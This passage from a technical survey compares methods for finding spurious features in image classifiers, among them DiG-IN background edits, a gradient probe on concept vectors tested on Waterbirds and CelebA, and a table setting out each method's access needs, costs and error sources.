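Disagreement between two classifiers does not always show which one is wrong. Augustin and colleagues compared ConvNeXt with a vision transformer and found pictures of empty wine glasses that ConvNeXt labelled "goblet" and the transformer labelled "red wine". They consider both labels wrong, because ImageNet has no class for an empty wine glass. In another comparison, a transformer trained to resist small adversarial changes kept its confidence on images of smooth, cartoon-like animals, while an ordinary transformer lost it. This suggests that the adversarially trained transformer relies more on shape and the ordinary one more on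 texture, but neither is necessarily biased.

The same framework can edit the background of a real photograph. The method first finds starting noise and prompt vectors that reproduce the photograph. It then raises or lowers the activation of an internal unit, with a penalty for changing the object. Augustin and colleagues applied this to two units that Salient ImageNet labels as spurious:

| Class and suspected feature | Original photograph | Unit raised | Unit lowered |
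|---|---|---|---|
| Fiddler crab, sand | 93% | 99% | 4% |
| Fiddler crab, sand | 86% | 95% | 16% |
| Prairie chicken, dry grass | 87% | 97% | 1% |
| Prairie chicken, dry grass | 57% | 80% | 0% |

The percentages are the classifier's confidence in the correct class. Lowering the unit's activation removed the sand or dry grass while the animal barely changed. This comes much closer to testing whether the background affects the classifier than finding a crab on sand with an ordinary prompt search does. But these units contribute to the class score, so lowering their activations would probably reduce the confidence even if the search had changed something else in the image. An edit that replaced the sand without using the classifier's gradients would be a cleaner test.

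Augustin and colleagues also tested whether a background could produce a label without the object. When they edited a photograph of a grey whale to strengthen a feature associated with fireboats, the classifier's confidence in "fireboat" rose from 0% to 97%. When they edited an image of a fireboat towards "great white shark", the water surface changed but no shark appeared, and confidence in "great white shark" rose from 2% to 29%. Like the empty lake in the first example, the edited images contain the suspected feature without the object.

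### A gradient probe on the classifier's own errors

With access to the network's internals and a set of labelled photographs, an auditor can search for biases without any generated images. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look inside the classifier for features that would have corrected its mistakes. They need the correct class of each photograph but no labels for backgrounds or other attributes. For each class, the method has these steps:

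1. Collect the photographs that the classifier assigns to the class and cut them into patches.
2. Record the network's activations for the patches, and express each list of activations as a sum of non-negative amounts of a few concept vectors. In the bird experiments there are ten per class.
3. Take the photographs that the classifier gets wrong and measure how much of each concept they contain.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations a, and take one step towards the correct answer: a′ = a − d∇L(a), where d is the step size. The network's weights do not change.
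5. Measure the concepts again and record which ones appeared or disappeared.

The reasoning is that a waterbird on land still has its bill and feet, so the step towards "waterbird" mostly has to add the missing water. For a landbird that the classifier has mistaken for a waterbird, the step should remove the water. The bias score of a concept is

½ (E<sub>FN</sub> + E<sub>FP</sub>).

E<sub>FN</sub> is the net share of missed examples of the class in which the step adds the concept, and E<sub>FP</sub> is the net share of examples wrongly assigned to the class in which it removes the concept. If the step adds a "sea" concept for eight of ten missed waterbirds and removes it for seven of ten landbirds labelled as waterbirds, the concept's bias score is ½ (0.8 + 0.7) = 0.75. A "bill" concept with shares of 0.1 and 0.2 would score 0.15.

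Vitry and colleagues treat scores above 0.55 as signs of bias. On Waterbirds, the patches for concepts above this threshold were mostly background. An image-labelling model described one landbird concept with words such as "bamboo" and used words such as "wave" and "sea" for waterbirds. Because this model only names the concepts at the end, a wrong name would not affect their scores. In DEXTER and UNBOX, by contrast, the words also guide the search.

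The threshold may produce some false alarms. In a test with coloured digits, Vitry and colleagues report that no concept in an unbiased network scored above 0.7, but some could have scored between 0.55 and 0.7.

They also tested the concepts by intervening in the network. For each test image, they subtracted the suspected concepts from the activations, rescaled the result to its original size and let the network finish the classification. As a control, they removed the same number of random concepts.

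| Concepts removed | Waterbirds: worst group | CelebA: worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 43.4% |
| Suspected biases | 63.8% | 53.8% |
| Random | 43.7% | 45.4% |

Removing concepts gives gains of 17.9 and 10.4 percentage points without retraining. These are much smaller than the gains from group DRO, but the test is more direct because it measures a concept's effect on the existing classifier, whereas retraining with DEXTER's words produces a new one. The evidence is stronger for Waterbirds than for CelebA, where the results of random removal varied widely, with a standard error of 17.9 points.

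The CelebA concepts also didn't clearly correspond to gender. One concept's labels included "human hair" and "hair wig", and its patches suggested hair shape and length. Hair length correlates with gender, which may explain why removing the concept helped. Vitry and colleagues think small patches cannot capture an attribute spread over the whole face.

The method needs enough misclassified photographs, so it may find little if the test photographs all share the training set's correlation and the classifier rarely misclassifies them. With real photographs, one concept can also combine several features, such as water and boats. An auditor with only black-box access cannot run the probe, but could get its patches from a developer and test the feature they suggest on edited photographs.

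### The methods compared

The table lists the classifier access and any labelled photographs that each method needs. "Scores" are the numbers the classifier returns for its classes. The methods' computing requirements are not directly comparable, because the researchers used different hardware and stopping rules.

| Method | Access needed | What it searches | What it returns | Cost | Main source of error |
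|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on pixels | weights | pixel values | an image | up to a few thousand gradient steps | unnatural images that people misread |
| XDream | scores | a generator's codes | an image | 10,000 queries per unit | the generator's limits, and naming what the image shows |
| DiffExplainer | weights | soft prompts | images | gradients through every denoising step | the generator's associations |
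| DEXTER | weights | words in a sentence | words and a written report | about ten minutes per class on three H100s | the generator's associations, and invented explanations in the report |
| UNBOX | scores | whole prompts | five words | up to about four hours per class on two H100s | the generator's associations, and words scored on a single image |
| Bias-to-Text | predicted labels, labelled photographs | captions of errors | keywords | captioning the misclassified photographs | words that accompany the cause |
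| Classifier-to-Bias | predicted labels | a language model's list of attributes | a bias score for each attribute | about 570 photographs per ImageNet class | photographs that do not match their captions, and biases missing from the list |
| SAIA | scores | hypotheses, tested on generated and edited images | a written explanation | about $3 for ten rounds | the language model's expectations and the generator's associations |
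| DiG-IN | weights, of two classifiers when comparing them | starting noise and prompt vectors | generated images or edited photographs | gradients through every denoising step | biases that both classifiers share, and edits that change more than intended |
| Gradient probe on concepts | weights and activations, labelled photographs | concept vectors inside the network | ranked concepts with example patches | one gradient per misclassified photograph, plus the decomposition | too few errors to study, and attributes that no small patch shows |
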